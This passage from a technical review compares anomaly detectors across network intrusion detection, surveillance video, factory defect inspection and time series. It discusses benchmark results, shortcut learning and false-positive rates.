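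Training on 14,805 additional labelled items from Gotham raised the decision tree's F1 from 0.17 to 0.64. A small recurrent network reached 0.59 with 2,961 items but fell to 0.43 with more, and a small convolutional network did not improve. The 16 columns therefore contain enough information to detect many of Gotham's attacks, but training on the other network had taught the models to use it in a way that worked poorly on Gotham.

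### Pretraining on traffic

UniOD ignores what the columns mean and keeps only the similarities between rows. Most pretrained models for networks instead learn from packets, in the hope that enough varied traffic will teach them how networks behave in general. *netFound* (2023) introduced a model that learned by filling in hidden parts of four billion flows from a US network with tens of thousands of users. Other such models include ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba. Pretraining doesn't automatically prevent shortcuts, because, according to *netFound*, a model pretrained on a narrow mix of traffic may learn the peculiarities of that mix.

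*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, SIGCOMM 2025) tested how much pretraining helps models recognise the application or website behind encrypted traffic. Earlier papers had reported accuracies of up to 98% on this task, but most of them split their data in a way that could put packets from the same flow in both the training and the test sets.

That matters because TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, numbers the data in each connection starting from a random number out of about four billion. All the packets in a connection have numbers close to that one, so a model trained on one packet can match the others by number and give them the same label. Timestamps in the headers have a similar effect.

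Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with ET-BERT on 120 websites. Except in the last row, they retrained the whole model on labelled packets.

| Training and test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| The same, starting from random weights instead of pretrained ones | 97.1% |
| The same, pretrained, with sequence numbers and timestamps scrambled in the test data | 19.5% |
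| The same, pretrained, without these numbers in training or test data | 52.2% |
| Each flow entirely in the training or the test data | 28.0% |
| Each flow entirely in one or the other, with frozen features | 10.9% |

The pretraining made almost no difference to the main score, which depended on numbers that would be useless for a new connection. Zhao and colleagues also found that for 71% of packets, none of the five nearest neighbours in ET-BERT's frozen features came from the same website. A nearest-neighbour detector would therefore get little useful information from these features.

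netFound did better in one respect. When Zhao and colleagues classified whole flows instead of packets, its accuracy was 28.0% with frozen features and 90.8% after retraining on labelled flows. The large gain suggests that netFound's design suits the task but that its frozen features, which a detector without labels would have to rely on, contain little of what is needed. Zhao and colleagues' own model, Pcap-Encoder, which they pretrained to answer questions about header fields, reached 71.3% with frozen features. Ordinary decision-tree methods using header fields chosen by experts did as well or better on single packets, and netFound, the slowest of the pretrained models, took up to about 2,000 times as long as the simplest method.

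One of the six tasks, telling malware from ordinary applications, was closer to intrusion detection than recognising websites is. Every model's frozen features gave at least 97.6% accuracy on this task. But the malware ran in a controlled environment, so the models may have distinguished the environments rather than the programs.

Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, looked for the cause in the features themselves. They took frozen features from four models, including netFound and ET-BERT, on five datasets, and computed the average similarity of two randomly chosen flows:

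A = mean of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over random pairs of flows i and j,

where h is a flow's feature vector. A value of 1 would mean that every flow points in the same direction. The average over the models was 0.86, so the features of quite different flows lie close together. Correcting this raised F1 by up to 0.35 in some tasks without any change to the models' design, which indicates that useful information was present but hard to reach. The features also depended on the payload, which is often encrypted or missing in practice, and did not separate broader conditions such as how the network manages congestion.

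### NetVAD

Fürst and colleagues built the most direct test of whether pretrained traffic features help to find attacks. Their detector, NetVAD, keeps netFound frozen and excludes addresses, ports, timestamps and payloads. It works in four steps:

1. netFound converts a flow into a grid of numbers E, and its later layers process the grid further.
2. A small network compresses the result into a short list of numbers, 16 for one dataset and 256 for the other.
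3. A second network tries to reconstruct E from that list.
4. The size of the reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

The two added networks form a variational autoencoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the short lists close to a standard Gaussian distribution. The networks train only on benign flows, so attacks should be harder to reconstruct, like defects in Dinomaly2.

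NetVAD needs labels only to choose its detection threshold. Fürst and colleagues used 1,287 benign flows and 2,000 attacks from the same dataset as the test data, and chose the threshold with the best F1 among those that raised false alarms on at most 5% of the benign flows. They kept that threshold fixed during testing. NetVAD detected 96.2% of the attacks in ToN-IoT, which Hossain and colleagues also used, at a false-positive rate of 5.0%. It detected 53.8% in IoT-23, a collection of malware running on connected devices.

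The detection rates behind these averages varied widely between attacks. NetVAD found 99.5% of the flows from one botnet in IoT-23 but only 3.4% of those from port scans, in which an attacker tries many ports to see which are open. Each flow in these scans is a single packet, which the neural networks reconstruct easily because it is so simple. Such a flow looks suspicious only alongside hundreds of similar ones, and NetVAD examines each flow separately. The scans in ToN-IoT were noisier, and NetVAD found 99.9% of their flows.

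The next table gives the macro F1, the average F1 score across attack types, for NetVAD and several simpler alternatives.

| Detector | ToN-IoT | IoT-23 |
|---|---|---|
| NetVAD | 95.9% | 47.6% |
| NetVAD with simpler added networks | 94.7% | 41.5% |
| Isolation forest on flow measurements | 88.9% | 17.5% |
| Isolation forest on netFound's features | 54.0% | 14.0% |
| NetVAD without pretraining | 19.0% | 16.7% |

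Fürst and colleagues conclude from the last row that pretraining is essential, which is true for a model of this size (about 1.3 billion parameters in the ToN-IoT version). But an isolation forest without pretraining came within seven points of the pretrained model on ToN-IoT, and it did worse with netFound's features than with the plain measurements. Pretraining had a clearer advantage on IoT-23, but the result there was still modest.

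Older detectors that Fürst and colleagues list for comparison also had high AUROCs. The best one reached 98.5% on ToN-IoT and 99.8% on IoT-23, while NetVAD reached 98.0% and 84.0%. The older detectors had access to payloads, which NetVAD doesn't use, so they would be less suitable for encrypted traffic.

NetVAD's 99.9% precision on ToN-IoT is a poor guide to practical use. Given its recall and false-positive rate, that precision is only possible if about 98% of the test flows are attacks. At the same rates, its precision would be about 16% on a network where 1% of flows are attacks.

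### Results on new and operating networks

NetVAD's results are evidence that features from a US production network are useful on laboratory networks of connected devices. The results aren't evidence that a notion of normality or attack transfers, because Fürst and colleagues trained NetVAD's added neural networks on benign traffic from each dataset they tested it on, rather than training on one network's benign traffic and testing on another network.

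*Self-Supervised Transformer-based Contrastive Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) pretrained a model on UNSW-NB15 and then trained it further on 0.1% of the labelled data from the target dataset. Its AUROC was between 91.7% and 99.1% on three targets. A simpler pretrained network that used summaries of flows came within one percentage point of it on all three. The target labels probably explain much of this performance, since even 0.1% of a large dataset can include examples of most of its attack campaigns.

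*Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested representations learned from tables of network flows, and the results depended heavily on the pair of datasets. With labelled training, AUROC was above 93% for transfers from two sources to the CIDDS dataset, but often between 54% and 85% for transfers to UNSW-NB15. An isolation forest, which uses no labels, reached an AUROC of 97% on UNSW-NB15 with a representation learned from CIDDS. Looking for unusual flows may therefore transfer better to UNSW-NB15 than looking for flows that resemble earlier attacks. However, the AUPR in that transfer was only 50%, so many alarms would still be false.

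Normal behavior is most likely to be the same everywhere when a technical standard defines it. *PLUME* (2026) trained a model to predict each piece of a recording, using only recordings of healthy Wi-Fi connections, and treated a low average probability as the sign of a fault. Its AUROC was at least 99% for each of five kinds of failed connection, with 50 recordings of each. Scoring recordings by the length of their packets reached 95% for wrong passwords but only 68% for one of the other faults. Every Wi-Fi device has to follow the same sequence of messages when it connects, so a missing reply is a fault on any network. Many attacks break no such rule, such as when someone logs in with a stolen password.

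Pretraining seems to reduce the amount of labelled data that a detector needs from a new network, but no study shows that it removes the need for local data. No published report seems to give the number of attacks found and alarms raised by a pretrained traffic detector on an operating network. Fürst and colleagues did not examine how fast NetVAD would run in production.

Many of these detectors would be ruled out by their false-positive rates alone. *BARS* (2026) describes false positives as the main obstacle to using machine learning for intrusion detection in practice. It gives the example of a network with ten million benign flows a day, where a false-positive rate of 1% produces 100,000 false alarms, far more than a security team can check. NetVAD's rate of 5% would produce 500,000. Limiting false alarms to 100 a day would require a rate of 0.001%, about 5,000 times lower than NetVAD's.

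## Asking multimodal models what is abnormal

A detector that receives only traffic data cannot distinguish a nightly backup from data theft, but an employee could explain the transfer in one sentence. Multimodal models, which accept images or video together with text and reply in text, can take such an explanation as input. The user can describe what counts as abnormal, or ask whether anything looks wrong and rely on the model's general knowledge.

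### Describing the event to look for

Ahn, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *AnyAnomaly*, built a detector for surveillance video that takes a short description from the user, such as "bicycle" or "fighting". It needs no training on surveillance footage and works in four steps:

1. It cuts the video into segments of 24 frames. CLIP picks the frame that best matches the description, and the detector adds three more frames spaced evenly over the segment.
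2. It makes two extra images. One is the chosen frame with the regions that match the description highlighted, using WinCLIP's comparison of image windows with words. The other shows the same part of all four frames in a two-by-two grid, so that a single picture contains the movement.
3. A multimodal model rates each of the three images from 0 to 1 for how clearly the description is present, and gives a one-sentence reason.
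4. A weighted sum of the three ratings is the segment's anomaly score.

Ahn and colleagues re-sorted ShanghaiTech's test videos by type of event. In the bicycle test, for example, only frames with a bicycle count as anomalies. The mean AUROC over 11 types was 85.7%, compared with 78.0% when the model simply rated every frame. The AUROC was 98.1% for fighting, 78.5% for bicycles and only 60.1% for running. On Avenue's five event types, the mean rose from 79.4% to 90.3%. Most of that gain came from recognising people walking too close to the camera, which the model could do only with the grid of frames.

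The model checks whether the image includes the event described in the prompt, which never mentions abnormality. The model needs to recognise bicycles and fights, but the user decides whether they are abnormal. This removes the conflicts between video datasets, because the operator of a campus camera can write "car" and the operator of a road camera can write "person".

To compare AnyAnomaly with ordinary detectors, Ahn and colleagues ran it once for each type of anomaly in a dataset and kept the highest score. Its AUROC was 87.3% on Avenue, 79.7% on ShanghaiTech and 74.5% on UBnormal. The best detectors trained on each dataset reached 91.3%, 81.3% and 72.8%. STEAL-Net, one of the ordinary detectors, dropped from 87.1% to 54.3% on Avenue when its training data came from another dataset.

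The comparison favours AnyAnomaly because it received a complete list of the events in the test. A real operator would have to think of them in advance, and the detector would probably miss any that were not listed. Ahn and colleagues also tuned the weights of the three ratings separately for each dataset. Changing the prompt to ask for a reason and to say that the event need not be the focus of the picture raised the mean on the Avenue events from 74.0% to 90.3%.

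### Training a detector to follow a definition

A detector can also learn from examples how to use definitions of abnormality. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector called LaGoVAD on PreVAD, a dataset in which about a third of the videos contain an anomaly. People assigned each video to a category, and a multimodal model then wrote a description of each anomaly, averaging about 23 words.

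In training, the definition is either a list of category names or a list of these descriptions. CLIP encodes the video and the definition separately, and another network combines them and computes the anomaly score. The same footage can therefore get different scores under different definitions. Liu and colleagues also spliced clips into longer videos during training, because the anomaly takes up much more of the running time in most web videos than it would in surveillance footage.

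LaGoVAD was tested on seven datasets without further training, using the names of each dataset's categories to write the definition of abnormality. The main comparison was VadCLIP, which was trained on the same videos. LaGoVAD outperformed it by 12 points on DoTA's driving accidents (an AUROC of 62.6% against 50.6%), by seven points on XD-Violence (an average precision of 74.3% against 67.4%), and by 0.6 to 3.9 points on the other five datasets.

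Only part of this lead comes from the definition. When Liu and colleagues left the definition out of the detection step, the average over the seven datasets fell from 76.4% to 73.8%, while the score on PreVAD itself changed by only 0.1 points. This agrees with Song and Lee's result for the same detector.

Such tests can't show much about whether a model follows definitions, since each dataset has only one definition. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of changing the definition with two videos from UCF-Crime. In one, thieves steal cattle, and LaGoVAD's score falls when the user leaves theft out of the definition. In the other, a dog knocks over a bin, an event labelled normal in the dataset, and the score rises when the user defines it as an anomaly.

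### Changing the definition at test time

*ESOM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpenDef-Bench, a benchmark in which the same event, such as a pet entering a meeting room, can be an anomaly under one definition and normal under another. It has 770 surveillance videos and 1,492 test items, each of which pairs a video with one definition. A definition lists between three and 20 categories, and some are hard to tell apart, such as "riding a bicycle with one hand" and "cycling with a passenger". The detector has to find the event and name its category, or answer that nothing on the list occurred.

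The paper's own detector, ESOM, uses the general multimodal model Qwen3-VL-8B without further training. A separate language model first turns the user's definition into a table that lists, for each category, what counts, what doesn't, and when the event begins and ends. The table uses letters in place of category names so that associations with the names don't influence the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B then goes through the video in overlapping 56-second windows, with a short written summary of the earlier windows, and reports the start and end of any event that matches a category in the table.

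The next table compares ESOM with LaGoVAD and three other detectors. HolmesVAU is a multimodal model trained on video anomalies, and LAVAD captions the footage and has a language model score the captions.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| HolmesVAU | 46.4% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| LaGoVAD | 48.2% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| LAVAD | 50.1% | 4.9% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole video at once | 54.9% | 10.2% | 12.7% |
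| Qwen3-VL-8B, in windows | 52.7% | 8.5% | 27.4% |
| ESOM | 59.2% | 15.9% | 32.7% |

All the detectors perform close to chance at finding when an event happens in OpenDef-Bench. ESOM reached 86.2% on UCF-Crime, so the drop is large. Changing definitions are not the only possible cause, because OpenDef-Bench also contains subtler events, such as someone smoking.

In an experiment that added ESOM's parts one by one, turning the definition into a table raised the share of correct categories from 27.4% to 31.9%, but the AUROC stayed at about 52%. The AUROC improved only with a better way to convert the model's answers into scores for each frame, and with memory of earlier windows. Much of the weakness therefore comes from the difficulty of finding a brief event in a long video, which a better definition doesn't solve.

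An easier test applies five definitions of abnormality to XD-Violence. ESOM had an AUROC of 89.3% on it, and LaGoVAD had 85.7%. But some of those definitions treat explosions as normal, which no real operator would want.

### Questions about factory defects

Most tests on factory products ask the model to judge for itself whether a product is defective. The standard benchmark is MMAD, which has 8,366 images and 39,672 multiple-choice questions. The images come from MVTec-AD, VisA, MVTec LOCO and GoodsAD, a dataset of supermarket goods. The questions cover seven tasks, including detecting a defect, classifying it, locating it and identifying the product. In the usual setting, the model also gets one image of a normal item.

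*Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for people and for models released up to 2026, including GPT-4o (2024) as an early reference point.

| | Defective or not | Type of defect | Location | Type of product | Mean of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 86.1% | 86.7% |
| Other people | 86.9% | 66.3% | 85.6% | 89.6% | 78.7% |
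| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 65.8% | 55.6% | 95.0% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 73.9% | 67.2% | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 64.9% | 62.3% | 95.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 62.3% | 60.3% | 92.5% | 74.5% |
| EVAD (Qwen3-VL-8B with close-ups) | 78.9% | 76.0% | 71.6% | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Averaging accuracy over tasks obscures the main weakness, which is detecting defects. GPT-5.5 names products better than human experts do, but it was right only 70% of the time about whether a product had a defect, barely better than GPT-4o. The strongest result for a general model comes from *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 on part of the benchmark. Gemini 3's mean accuracy over five tasks was 89.3% on the MVTec-AD questions and 82.3% on the VisA questions, compared with 81.7% and 77.3% for GPT-5 mini. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a lower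 limit on what current models can do.

Chen and colleagues' results with their method, EVAD, suggest that models often miss a defect because they do not examine the right part of the image closely enough. In EVAD, Qwen3-VL-8B first judges the whole picture and names up to three parts worth checking. A second model locates these parts, and Qwen3-VL-8B examines close-ups of them and of up to 16 further regions. It rates the evidence for and against a defect in each, then reconsiders its answer using the three most informative views. This raised its accuracy by 13.7 points on the type of defect and 11.3 points on the location, without any training. Its accuracy on whether a product was defective rose by 13.8 points on GoodsAD but fell by 1.6 points on VisA.

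Training a model to explain defects can make it worse at detecting them. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that JUDO, a specialised model, beat the general model it was built from by 20 points at describing defects, but was less accurate at judging whether a defect was present (64.5% versus 70.5%). The InspectorGPT model has the highest mean score on MMAD among the models here, 82.4%, but scores only 73.9% on judging whether a defect is present.

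MMAD's multiple-choice format is another limitation. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises it for not resembling the open questions that inspectors ask. The answer options can also help a model identify a defect it would not have found unaided.

### Marking the defect

*MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests models without giving them answer options. It contains 127,137 images of 188 products from 14 public collections, with boxes drawn by hand around the defects. The model receives a normal image and a new one, and must determine whether the new one shows a defect and, if so, give the coordinates of a box around it. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least 10% of the area the two cover together, which is a lenient threshold.

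The table gives accuracy at detecting defects, followed by accuracy at locating them. Anomaly-R1 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training on the other collections in MMR-AD.

| Model | MVTec-AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% / 41.8% | 65.8% / 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% / 34.4% | 65.7% / 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0% / 8.9% | 65.9% / 2.2% |
| Anomaly-R1 | 88.8% / 66.3% | 74.9% / 36.4% |
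| PatchCore, full set of normal images | 93.8% / 73.2% | 83.0% / 44.9% |

GPT-5 found 94.5% of the defective products in VisA, but its precision was only 63.3%. These figures and its accuracy imply that it also flagged roughly 70% of the defect-free products. PatchCore did better on both datasets, although Yao and colleagues chose its threshold to suit the test data, which gives it some advantage.

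Anomaly-R1's gains show that a model can learn to locate defects on products from collections it hasn't trained on. Accuracy rose further, from 88.8% to 91.0% on MVTec-AD and from 74.9% to 79.0% on VisA, when the prompt listed the kinds of defect each product can have and told the model to ignore other small differences. The picture of a normal product mattered more, since without it accuracy was 81.7% on MVTec-AD and 62.5% on VisA. But the lists came from the test collections' labels, so a factory that didn't yet know its own faults would benefit less from them.

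Written definitions had a similar effect on images of chip-manufacturing defects. In *LDU-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 detected defects with an F1 of 0.93 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an F1 of 0.88, but both were poor at naming a defect's shape (0.20 and 0.27). Explaining each label in the prompt, instead of only listing the labels, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53% to 63%. For products where parts can be missing or misplaced, *ADClaw* (2026) gives a frozen model pictures of normal products and explicit rules, and reports the highest image AUROC in its comparison on MVTec LOCO.

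Memorised test images could inflate some of these results. MVTec-AD has been public since 2019, and companies seldom publish the full list of images their models were trained on. Without EVAD's close-ups, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly judged whether a product was defective for 86.9% of MVTec-AD but only 60.3% of GoodsAD, which is several years newer. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but GoodsAD's products may also be harder to judge. Testing the model on new photographs of comparable products would distinguish between the two explanations.

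Correct answers also cannot establish that a model has one shared representation of abnormality. A model with a single internal feature that responds to cracked capsules, missing screws and street fights would give the same answers as a model with separate knowledge about each. A more direct test would be to train a linear probe on the model's internal features to recognise factory defects, then check whether it also detects fights or tumours.

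### Time series as pictures

A multimodal model can also examine a time series plotted as a line chart. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tiny but Trusted* on 740 series from four public benchmarks. The model has to report the start and end of each anomaly, and a reported stretch counts as correct if it overlaps a true anomaly at all.

| Detector | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
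|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | plot | 22.4% | 31.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | plot | 28.2% | 58.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | plot | 22.5% | 68.1% | 33.8% |
| Chronos, forecast errors | numbers | 27.1% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Isolation forest | numbers | 48.9% | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| VisAnomReasoner | plot | 72.1% | 75.9% | 73.9% |

The general models did worse than an isolation forest, mainly because they raised too many false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 517 of the 759 anomalies but also flagged 1,784 normal stretches. On VisA's factory images, it missed about half of the defects, but most of its alarms were correct. The two tests count errors differently, but the contrast suggests that the model applies different standards of abnormality to photographs and plots.

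VisAnomReasoner is Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on 2,576 labelled series with written explanations of their anomalies. Training on the labels alone raised F1 from 33.8% to 61.9%, and adding the explanations raised it to 73.9%. But it scored only 25.4% on how well the stretches it reported matched the true ones, compared with 20.5% for the isolation forest.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the same models on TSB-AD-U, the single-channel part of TSB-AD, using an F1 score computed over individual time points. VisAnomReasoner still came first with 62.9%, but the order below it changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came second with 49.5%, and the isolation forest dropped to 13.1%. TSB-AD and VisAnomReasoner's training data both draw on the UCR archive, so VisAnomReasoner may have seen some of the test series in training.

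Plots did worse against a newer dedicated detector. In *VETime*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared their detector on four datasets with three methods that prompt a multimodal model. The table gives the VUS-PR and the time for each series.

| Detector | NAB | YAHOO | SMAP | MSL | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VETime | 33.0% | 88.6% | 60.7% | 42.8% | 0.02–0.04 |
| VLM4TS | 27.9% | 33.1% | 52.3% | 33.6% | 6.8–9.3 |
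| VisualTimeAnomaly | 26.9% | 13.1% | 11.9% | 17.9% | 2.3–2.9 |
| AnomLLM | 19.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 3.4–4.0 |

VLM4TS, the best of the prompted methods, uses an image encoder to propose suspicious stretches and a multimodal model to check them. The check raised the encoder's score by one to seven points. On NAB, VLM4TS did better than TimeRCD, the detector trained on artificial anomalies, which scored 24.3%. On YAHOO, however, TimeRCD scored 84.4%, more than twice VLM4TS's score. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to the loose match between parts of a picture and exact moments in time.

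VETime converts the time series into an image by folding it into a grid, with successive cycles side by side, rather than drawing a line chart. It uses no language. A frozen image encoder computes features from the grid, and a trained network matches them to the right moments in the series and combines them with features from the raw numbers. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 million artificial data points and no real series. Its VUS-PR was 33.0% on NAB and 33.9% on WSD, another test dataset, compared with 24.3% and 21.8% for a version that used only the numbers. Features from an image model can thus help find anomalies in time series if another network is trained to use them.
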